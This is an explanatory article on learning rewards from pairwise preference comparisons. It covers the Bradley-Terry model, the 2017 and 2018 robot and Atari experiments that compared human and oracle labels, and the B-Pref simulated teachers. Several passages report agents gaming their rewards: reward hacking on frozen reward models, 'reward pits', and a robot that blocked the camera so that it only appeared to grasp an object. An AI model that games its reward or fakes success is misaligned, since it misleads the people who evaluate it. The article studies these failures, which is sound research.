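# Learning Rewards from Preference Comparisons, and How Far Synthetic Labels Can Stand In for People

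## How a reward is learned from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent using comparisons between examples of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which scores how well the agent is doing at every step, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. In the preference-based version, a labeller watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. A neural network learns to assign scores that agree with those choices, and the agent trains on these scores as its reward.

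Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind the method in 1952. Two groups independently brought preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn language models into chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) now counts it as one component of a longer training process for those models. Robot-learning papers such as *PrefO2O* (2026) still fit rewards with the 1952 formula.

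In much of the research, a program that already knows the task's reward or, more recently, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. How well these labels can replace a person's depends partly on what information the method uses from each label.

### Agents, rewards and clips

At each step, an agent observes the current state of its environment (joint angles and speeds for a simulated robot, the last few frames for a video game) and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the action, nowadays a neural network. In the standard setting, the agent also receives a reward after each action. The return is the sum of those rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly. Christiano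 and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step in Atari games and 0.995 in robot tasks.

Forward speed works well enough as a reward for a running robot. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is harder to put into a formula, and a formula that looks right can still reward the wrong behavior. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's own reward, and the agent reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. An agent trained with 200 comparisons from a human walked on both legs.

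A person could instead score each clip, say from 1 to 10. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on robot control. Scores need a fixed standard, so a 6 from the first hour, when the agent only flails, has to mean the same as a 6 from the fifth. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that an absolute judgement relies on an implicit baseline. In a comparison, the other clip is the baseline. But a comparison carries less information than a score, at most one bit. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with so little information in each label, a reward model can credit features that merely accompany good behaviour.

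The clips show segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions. In the 2017 experiments, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, in the Atari games. Raters needed some time to understand any clip, and after that their time grew roughly in line with clip length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length at which the initial time no longer dominated the total. The rater could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" pairs and added the other answers to the dataset as preference labels.

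### From choices to numbers

The reward model is a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. Nobody ever supplies the correct number for any step, so training needs some assumption that connects step-by-step rewards to choices between clips. The Bradley-Terry model is that assumption. Write S₁ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over the first segment and S₂ for the sum over the second. Then

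P(first preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the total reward inside it, and ignore what is about to happen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this and propose that people judge by regret instead, a measure of how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

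Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices probable. The usual measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred)]

Here μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the labeller chose the first segment, the reverse if the labeller chose the second, and μ₁ = μ₂ = 1/2 for a tie. The training program sums or averages this quantity over all the labels.

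Suppose the current reward model gives two 25-step segments average rewards of 0.04 and 0.02 per step, so the sums are 1.0 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first segment is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62. The loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47 if the labeller chooses the first segment and −ln 0.38 = 0.97 if the labeller chooses the second.

The slope of the loss determines the direction of each update. Its derivative with respect to S₁ is P − μ₁, here 0.62 − 1 = −0.38, and with respect to S₂ it is +0.38. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the rewards in the chosen segment and lowers those in the rejected one. If a few updates take the sums to 1.1 and 0.4, the prediction rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40. A surprising label moves the model more than an expected one. If the labeller had picked the second segment, the first update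 would have gone in the opposite direction, with a gradient magnitude of 0.62 instead of 0.38. A tie pulls the two sums together, with a magnitude of 0.12 in this example.

Because S₁ is a plain sum, training pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip equally, including any step where the robot stumbled. The network can tell good steps from bad ones only because similar states appear in other clips with other outcomes. A sum of 1.0 fits a label equally well whether it comes from 25 equal rewards or from one large reward and 24 zeros, but the agent trains on the individual rewards. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch badly damages credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve the reward.

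Labellers sometimes click the wrong clip. Under the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair whose reward sums differ by 10 adds about 10 to the loss, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The predicted probability of either choice then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one wrong label adds at most about 3 to the loss.

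### The training loop

Collecting all the labels first and training afterwards would be simpler. But an agent that has learned something visits states that no early clip contained, and there the reward model is guessing. In Pong, with every label taken from the start of training, the 2017 agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and rallied forever. So acting, labelling and fitting alternate:

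1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The program draws pairs of segments from the store and sends them to the labeller.
3. The labeller compares each pair, and the answers join the dataset of preference labels.
4. The program refits the reward model to the dataset.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's outputs, and the cycle starts again.

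Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting side by side, each at its own pace; in PEBBLE the steps alternate at fixed intervals.

The first round of comparisons is difficult because an untrained agent mostly twitches, so neither clip shows much of the task. In the 2017 robot tasks, a quarter of all labels came from this stage, and the rate of labelling gradually fell afterwards. PEBBLE instead first trains the agent for 10,000 steps without labels, rewarding it only for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This gives the labeller more varied behaviour to compare.

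A second difficulty is that the reward keeps changing while the agent trains on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and so never train on outdated rewards, but these algorithms need a great deal of experience. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, which also learns from old experience, and recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with and without this relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot and found that relabelling alone improved results considerably.

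### Which pairs to label

A set of 1,000 segments has 499,500 possible pairs. Labelling them all is impractical, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes for labels from a vision-language model, and most pairs would do little to improve the reward model. Recent work such as *UBP2* (2026) treats choosing which pairs to compare as a planning problem under a limited budget.

The simplest way to choose which pairs to label is to draw them at random. The most common alternative uses an ensemble, meaning several reward models that differ in their starting weights or in the data they see. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random resample of the labels. They put the three models' rewards on a common scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward. To choose pairs for labelling, they drew ten times as many candidates as they needed, used each model to predict the labeller's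 choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

PEBBLE's default rule selects pairs by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is near 0.5. This rule and disagreement sampling can choose different pairs. Suppose the three models put the chance of the first clip winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Disagreement sampling selects the first pair, where a label would show at least one model to be wrong. The entropy rule selects the second, which has higher average entropy (0.69 against 0.45), even though the models' predictions are already identical. Kaufmann and colleagues object to average entropy because it measures the expected randomness of the answer and so favours the pairs that are hardest for a person to judge.

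The experiments don't show this to be a practical problem, at least with synthetic labels. In the PEBBLE study, Lee and colleagues found that both rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two easier robots. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) again found that both rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot. They found no gain from a rule that spreads queries evenly over the available behaviour. In some of the 2017 tasks, querying by disagreement did worse than random choice. These results probably overstate how well entropy sampling would work with human labellers, because a program that compares exact sums can label a near-tie as easily as any other pair.

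### What comparisons leave undetermined

Labels on equal-length segments cannot determine a constant c added to the reward of every step, however many labels are collected. With 25-step segments, both sums rise by 25c, so the difference between them stays the same. In the worked example, c = 1 changes the sums from 1.0 and 0.5 to 26.0 and 25.5, but the probability is still 0.62 and the loss is still 0.47.

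*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with infinite data, and that this ambiguity matters only if those functions lead to different results in use. Often it is harmless. For example, when every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

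When the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, adding a constant to the reward at each step can reverse which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A direct 10-step route returns −10 and a 100-step route returns −100, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the returns to +10 and +100. The best policy now avoids the goal, even though both reward functions rank every pair of equal-length clips the same way.

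Researchers have mostly avoided the problem. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and used only fixed-length episodes, replacing early endings, such as when a robot falls over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They said they did this because the moment an episode ends reveals information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant partly explains why fixed-length episodes became common. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another solution, which treats the end of an episode as a state the agent never leaves and fixes the reward there at 0. The constant then affects fewer steps in a clip that runs past the end, so it no longer cancels.

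### The oracle labeller

An oracle labeller, or scripted teacher, is a program that always prefers the segment with the larger total true reward. The true reward is the task's hand-written reward function, which the agent never sees. In the B-Pref paper by Lee and colleagues, the oracle chooses the second segment if the totals are equal. The 2017 oracle could also declare ties, which were fairly common in games where most clips contain no points.

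Researchers rely on synthetic labels partly because human labeling becomes expensive when experiments are repeated, and partly because a program can answer immediately at any hour. Human raters in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for the same run. But testing five methods on four tasks, with ten runs each and 1,000 labels per run, takes 200,000 labels, or more than 220 hours at four seconds each. Raters also have to be available while the agents train, because the clips come from the current policy.

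An oracle also makes the finished agent easier to score, because the same true reward that produces the labels is used to evaluate the agent. With human labels, there may be no agreed score for how well the agent did what the person wanted, since nobody can observe a person's reward function directly. An experiment with an oracle measures how much of a known reward the method recovers when the labels follow that reward exactly.

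Human labels would differ from the oracle's even if people rarely made mistakes. The oracle can compare quantities that no viewer sees. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, which are invisible in a clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed those terms from the true reward. Perfectly consistent labels can also omit information about the size of a reward. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of a prize or a loss of 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. An oracle that compares one-step clips ranks prize above safe above loss in both cases, so its labels are identical. If a labeller erred more often on close calls, the error rate would reveal the size of the prize. Lee and colleagues called it unrealistic to evaluate methods only on the ideal labeller, and built B-Pref around simulated teachers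 that make mistakes.

Language models can also produce synthetic labels. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares images of a simulated robot arm at work. It has no access to the true reward and judges from what it can make out in the images, so it can make mistakes that an oracle by definition cannot. It can also label tasks that have no true reward, for which an oracle is impossible.

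### Scoring a run

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Lee and colleagues in B-Pref divide by what the same kind of agent achieves with direct access to the true reward:

normalised return = return of the agent trained on the learned reward / return of the agent trained on the true reward

Both returns are calculated from the true reward. An agent that reaches 720 where the comparison agent reaches 900 has a normalised return of 0.8. Values above 1 are possible, since a learned reward sometimes guides an agent better than the hand-written one. The ratio is meaningful only when returns are positive. If an agent scores −200 and the comparison agent scores −100, the ratio is 2 even though the agent did worse. A value near 1 also means very little on a task where the comparison agent fails. For robot-arm tasks, B-Pref uses the success rate instead.

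Any such figure has to be reported with its label budget, training budget and number of seeds. The label budget is the number of preference labels a run may use. The PEBBLE experiments on walking and running robots compared budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 labels. The training budget is the number of environment steps, which was 50 million for the Atari agents of 2017. A seed is one repetition of the run with its own random numbers, and results can differ a lot between seeds. Both the PEBBLE and the B-Pref experiments used ten seeds. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs, so that one unusually good or bad run doesn't determine the result.

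The two budgets interact. If a run of 1 million steps receives its last labels at step 900,000, the agent has 100,000 steps left to learn from the finished reward model, whereas the comparison agent had the right reward from the first step. A low normalised return can therefore result from a bad reward model, or from a good one that was finished too late for the agent to learn enough from it.

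## Robot and Atari experiments with human and synthetic labels, 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 15 tasks, using labels from people in some runs and from an oracle in others. The results give an early measure of how well oracle labels predict the effect of human labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine Atari games with a different learning algorithm, and the human labels looked worse there.

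### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In two, the agent balances one or two poles on a moving cart, and in a third it brings the tip of a robot arm to a target. In the other five, it moves a body to the right: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a "cheetah" and a four-legged ant.

People supplied 700 labels per task, and the oracle supplied 350, 700 or 1,400. Other agents trained on the true reward. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched the true-reward agents on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than the oracle's. Depending on the task, Christiano and colleagues found them anywhere from half as efficient (700 human labels achieved about what 350 synthetic ones did) to equally efficient.

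On Ant, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The contractors who labelled the clips had written instructions to judge the ant first on standing upright and second on speed to the right. The oracle labelled clips by adding up the true reward, which also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less. The advantage of the human labels may therefore have come more from the contractors' rule, which made the task easier to learn, than from the fact that people applied it. A program could also have put standing upright first, but Christiano and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

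The instructions also shaped the labels for the other robots. For the hopper and the walker, they told contractors to look first at movement to the right and to use the height of the body to break near-ties. For the arm, contractors had to prefer a clip in which it stayed at a middling distance from the target throughout over one in which it was near for a while and far away for a while. The instructions also told them to judge only what they could see in the clip, which pushes people towards judging by partial return. These experiments therefore measured how accurately people could apply a researcher's rule by eye to 1.5 seconds of video. They are much weaker evidence of how someone would judge the same clips without guidance.

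The comparison has other weaknesses. The results for synthetic labels and for the true reward average five runs, but each human result comes from a single run, which can mislead because reinforcement learning is erratic. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz re-ran settings that had worked on a toy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one run out of three succeeded. Because time was short, one of the 2017 paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked, provided the labels for the arm and the cheetah. Progress on the hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

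The true reward also left out the benchmark's torque penalties. This was sensible for testing the method, but it removed a known source of disagreement between people and the oracle. The gap between human and synthetic labels would probably have been wider on the original benchmark rewards.

### Why 1,400 synthetic labels slightly beat the true reward

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, because the synthetic labels contain only rankings by that same reward. They suggest the cause is reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. They argue that the reward model assigns positive rewards to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward.

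Suppose a robot has fallen over and its true reward depends only on forward speed. Getting up earns nothing until the robot starts to run. But a clip in which it gets up and takes a first step is preferred to one in which it lies still, and fitting the reward model raises the predicted reward of every moment in the preferred clip, including those spent getting up. The agent then receives reward for the right movement about a second earlier than it would under the true reward. Spreading credit across a clip would help here, though it is usually a defect of the method.

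No experiment in the paper isolates this effect. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add two less interesting possibilities: a change in the relative scale of the rewards, and their use of entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus is a serious rival explanation because they added it to keep agents exploring while the learned reward changed, but apparently didn't use it for agents trained on the true reward. Slightly better exploration could therefore explain the small advantage.

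Shaping has remained a popular explanation for unexpectedly good learned rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on both which clip a labeller prefers and how strongly. It reports higher returns than a Bradley-Terry baseline in MuJoCo, even though its reward models are only marginally more accurate. The paper's explanation, again a hypothesis, is that the learned reward is better shaped.

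### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers blanked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't read it. They also hid the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. People gave 5,500 labels per game, again in a single run. The other results average three runs.

Christiano and colleagues give conflicting numbers of synthetic labels for the Atari experiments. They write that they compared the human runs with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, but these are the numbers from the robot experiments and are almost certainly a copying error. A few lines later they report results for 3,300 synthetic labels on BeamRider and Pong. They also write that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, and 3,300 is 40% fewer than 5,500, the number used in their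 ablations, which remove one component of the method at a time. Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 scores under 3,300 and 5,500 labels too. There may also have been runs with a third, larger number of labels, since the 2017 paper mentions a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels" and the 2018 table shows only 20 at both 3,300 and 5,500.

Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, they came near that level but took longer. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved substantially but never reached that level.

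On most Atari games, human labels performed about the same as an equal number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors within a run, or an uneven pace of labelling. When a contractor labels many clips in one sitting, most of them show the agent at the same stage of training, so the labels cover a narrow range of situations. Only the first of these reasons is a fault in human judgement. The uneven pace is a scheduling problem that would also affect synthetic labels produced on the same schedule.

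Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, was one of two exceptions to the pattern. The agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. DeepMind's account of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, says that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout".

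In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on oracle labels or the true reward. Points come from overtaking, and the learning algorithm, A3C, rarely overtook another car by trying random actions. The oracle's labels didn't help with this, but people tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, so the agent earned reward for approaching cars before it could pass them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) concluded from such cases that people sometimes shape a reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward function.

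### Behaviour that no oracle could label

Human labels can also teach a task for which nobody has written a reward. Christiano and colleagues labelled clips themselves to train three new behaviours. The hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 labels, which took less than an hour to provide. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant flip. The cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. With about 1,300 labels, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

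Human evaluators can be misled by how a behaviour looks on camera. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators accepted this until the researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. An oracle that computes the reward from the simulator's coordinates would not make this mistake. A simulated teacher that flips labels at random would not reproduce it either, because the human error consistently favours one behaviour, which training then reinforces.

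### Labels collected only at the start

The ablations used only synthetic labels, so human error did not affect the results. In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training. This produced the endless Pong rallies, and agents trained this way generally did poorly.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model learns only part of the true reward from early clips. In Pong, it apparently learned only that letting the ball past is bad. DeepMind adds that the reward model's estimates for unfamiliar situations can be too high, which encourages the agent to stay in situations that nobody has labelled.

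Every label in that experiment was correct. The failure occurred because the oracle had labelled only early clips, and people labelling the same clips would have left the same gap. Synthetic labels are a useful stand-in here, since a method that fails with a perfect labeller has a problem that better human labelling won't fix.

Another ablation replaced comparisons with exact scores. The oracle gave the total true reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict it. Although a score contains more information than a comparison, scores worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict exactly. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

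### Nine games, with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, kept six of its seven Atari games. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings of expert play, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which points are hard to score by chance. They replaced A3C with a version of DQN, an off-policy algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. They also kept the rewards of stored steps up to date, as PEBBLE later did.

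The larger change was to start from demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate them. Labelling then began with clips from the imitating agent, followed by the usual cycle of acting, labelling and fitting for 50 million agent steps. The full label budget was 6,800, and other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. At the team's rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about nine hours to provide all 6,800.

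Most runs used an oracle, with three repetitions each. The scores below, from an appendix, compare agents trained on the full budget of synthetic labels with agents trained on the true reward. Both groups had demonstrations, and the label-trained group also had some automatically generated labels.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
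| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |

Pong has no ratio because its score, a margin over the opponent, can be negative. Ibarz and colleagues also caution that the two groups can't be compared on equal terms, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

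Performance on Seaquest collapsed because the agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface for air. As in 2017, a penalty replaced the end of each game, but the penalty was small, and staying underwater gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. Surfacing with a full load of divers earns far more than shooting does, but the size of a reward is hard to learn from comparisons. To learn that one reward is much larger than another, the reward model needs other pairs that link the two through intermediate values.

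### Where human labels did worse

In the human runs, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning labelled clips under the same instructions as in 2017, with the full label budget and with half of it. Human labels beat synthetic ones only on Beamrider, which Ibarz and colleagues thought was probably due to reward shaping. Human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same as synthetic labels on most of the remaining games.

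A poor score with synthetic labels can have two causes: the reward model fits the labels badly, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more, since the person may choose the wrong clip by mistake or may want something other than a high game score. To separate these causes, the team plotted the predictions of trained reward models against the true reward, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agreed perfectly, all the points would fall on a straight line.

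With synthetic labels, the predicted rewards generally tracked the game's score well, especially over 1,000 steps. With human labels, they did not track it on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the three games with the clear deficits. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score does not penalise deaths, and an agent trained to avoid them became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain predicted reward by deliberately missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

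Ibarz and colleagues had expected human labels to help most in games that need exploration, since a person can see which direction looks promising and favour clips that head that way. The labels show that the annotator did prefer such clips. But this preference created what they called "reward pits", where the agent kept collecting reward for seeming to explore while repeating the same fruitless behaviour. For example, if walking towards a door earns reward and walking away carries no penalty, an agent can walk back and forth in front of the door forever. A person can't see this loop in a 1.7-second clip that shows only a character heading for the door.

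Potential-based shaping is a standard way to shape a reward without creating pits. It gives each state a score, called its potential, for how promising it is, and adds the change in potential to the true reward. Leaving aside discounting, an agent that walks towards a door and back again gains nothing from the shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential from a vision-language model's preference labels. To test the effect of bad labels, the researchers replaced that model with an oracle on a door-opening task for a robot arm and flipped its labels at fixed rates. Even with every label wrong, the agent learned to pursue the true goal and did better than an agent with the true reward alone. In the 2018 experiments, the contractors' labels supplied the agent's entire reward, so a badly shaped preference changed the goal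 itself.

In some games, the differences between human and oracle labels had little effect. The human-trained reward model for Qbert missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its predictions followed the true reward closely over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Enduro, human and synthetic labels both produced well-aligned rewards.

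Timing may have put the human runs at a further disadvantage. The oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. Between those sessions, the human-trained reward model received no correction for new behaviour the agent had discovered. The main comparison doesn't include an oracle with the same delay, which would be needed to measure the effect.

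### How much do mistaken labels cost?

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of their human labels were wrong. The reward model allows for 10% of answers being random, but half of random answers are right by chance, so this covers an error rate of only 5%.

To find out whether such mistakes could explain the human results, the team added wrong labels to the oracle's at several rates. The runs used the full label budget and the same set-up as the human runs. At the rates seen in people, mistakes made little difference in most games but were significantly harmful in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and end in a tie. The reward model has to learn almost everything from the few informative labels, which probably explains why a few wrong ones did so much damage.

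The test helps explain the deficits in Breakout and Pong, where random mistakes at a realistic rate did little harm but human labels did clearly worse. The likelier cause is the labeller's different goal, perhaps together with the labelling delay. Adding random errors to an oracle would therefore not have predicted the human results on these games, because a simulated teacher would have needed the labeller's preference for hitting the ball.

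### Preferences that made an agent worse

On Private Eye, a detective game in which points are very rare, adding preference labels to imitation seriously hurt the agent's performance, even when the labels were correct. The expert's demonstrations on this game averaged about 72,000 points. In the other eight games, adding preference labels improved on imitation alone.

Ibarz and colleagues note that imitation is hard to beat on Private Eye even with the true reward, where the agent reached only 42,500. A high proportion of the labels were also ties, and a reward model fitted mostly to ties has little basis for distinguishing one state from another. Training on its output would then pull the agent away from the expert's behaviour without leading it to better play, though the paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

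The remedy was to generate extra labels from the demonstrations. The program paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. The first 500 pairs yielded 1,000 additional labels without any work from an annotator. With these labels, the agent scored 52,000 on Private Eye, and results also improved on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. The automatic labels hurt results on Breakout. The best strategy there is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, but the expert never did this, so the agent couldn't learn it from labels that always favoured the expert.

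### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

An agent that trains alongside its reward model gets the finished model only at the end of training. To test whether this hurts the agent's performance, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. From its first step, the new agent had a reward model trained on all the labels, so it should have learned more easily.

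The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model was still learning. So waiting for the reward model to improve did not limit the original agents in runs of this length. The new agent did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The paper plots one run for each of these games, and in all three the predicted reward rises while the game score falls sharply. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued, a failure known as reward hacking.

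These reward models were trained on synthetic labels and had already been used to train a successful agent. They predicted the true reward fairly well over 1,000 steps but less accurately over 25. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to this short-term inaccuracy, since in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, a model might give reward when the character comes close to a key instead of when it picks the key up. In normal play the total looks right, because approaching a key usually leads to taking it. But a new agent may learn to approach the key repeatedly, collecting reward each time without picking it up.

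When labelling continues during training, reward hacking soon appears in the clips and the labeller marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. While labelling continued, they saw temporary episodes in which the score fell as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 fit the same explanation, because that agent also kept changing after labelling had stopped.

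The agent's success in the original run was therefore weak evidence about the reward model. It showed that the model's rewards were a good guide in the states that one agent visited while people or an oracle kept correcting the model. A different agent learning from scratch takes a different route and can reach states where nobody checked the model's predictions.

### Do people shape rewards well?

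Both teams observed that people reward progress as well as points, even when told to judge only what happens in the clip. They disagreed about whether this helped. Christiano and colleagues credited it with the wins on Ant and Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that synthetic feedback was more effective than human feedback, and cited an earlier argument by MacGlashan and others that people are bad at shaping rewards.

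Differences in the behaviours people rewarded explain part of the conflict. In the ant and driving tasks, doing more of the rewarded behaviour leads to the true goal. An ant that stays upright is in a position to run, and a car that closes in on another is about to overtake it. In Pong, an agent must hit the ball to win, but it can keep hitting the ball without ever scoring. It is even easier to stay alive in Montezuma's Revenge without making progress, because the agent can just stand still.

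The learning algorithm explains more of the advantage that human labels had on Enduro. In the 2018 paper's comparison without demonstrations, A3C with synthetic labels scored 0 at both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, while DQN scored 1,400 with 3,400 synthetic labels and 1,600 with 6,800. Human shaping helped A3C learn to overtake, which it couldn't do by itself, but DQN didn't need that help. Christiano and colleagues had noted that their human-trained Enduro agent was about as good as DQN. On Beamrider, however, A3C scored 10,000 and DQN only 3,000 to 4,000. Whether human or synthetic labels work better may therefore depend on the algorithm.

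The result on Qbert also changed. Human labels failed there in 2017, but in 2018 they were not clearly worse than synthetic labels. The most likely reason is that the 2018 agent began by imitating expert demonstrations, which gave the labeller recognisable play to judge.

It is still unsettled whether human or synthetic labels work better on Breakout. Human labels did clearly worse in 2018, but *Uni-RLHF* (2024) found the opposite. It trained agents on fixed recordings of play with 2,000 labelled pairs per game, and the average Breakout score was 33.5 with crowd workers' labels and 3.0 with synthetic ones. An agent learning from a fixed recording can't seek out easy hits after a restart, so a labeller's preference for hitting the ball may do less harm there. Chance could also account for some of the reversal, since one study used three seeds and the other had a single human run.

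## Simulated teachers that make mistakes: the B-Pref benchmark

B-Pref, published in 2021, tests learning algorithms on six scripted labellers. One is the oracle, and the other five differ from it in ways that people might. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep the speed and easy scoring of an oracle without assuming perfect labels.

### How a simulated teacher labels a pair

A single short program produces all six labellers, which differ only in its settings. Given two segments, it works through four steps:

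1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If both totals are below a skip threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth choosing.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses at random, with P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D₁ − D₂))). D₁ and D₂ are the segments' total true rewards with the early steps discounted.
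4. With probability ε, it reverses the choice.

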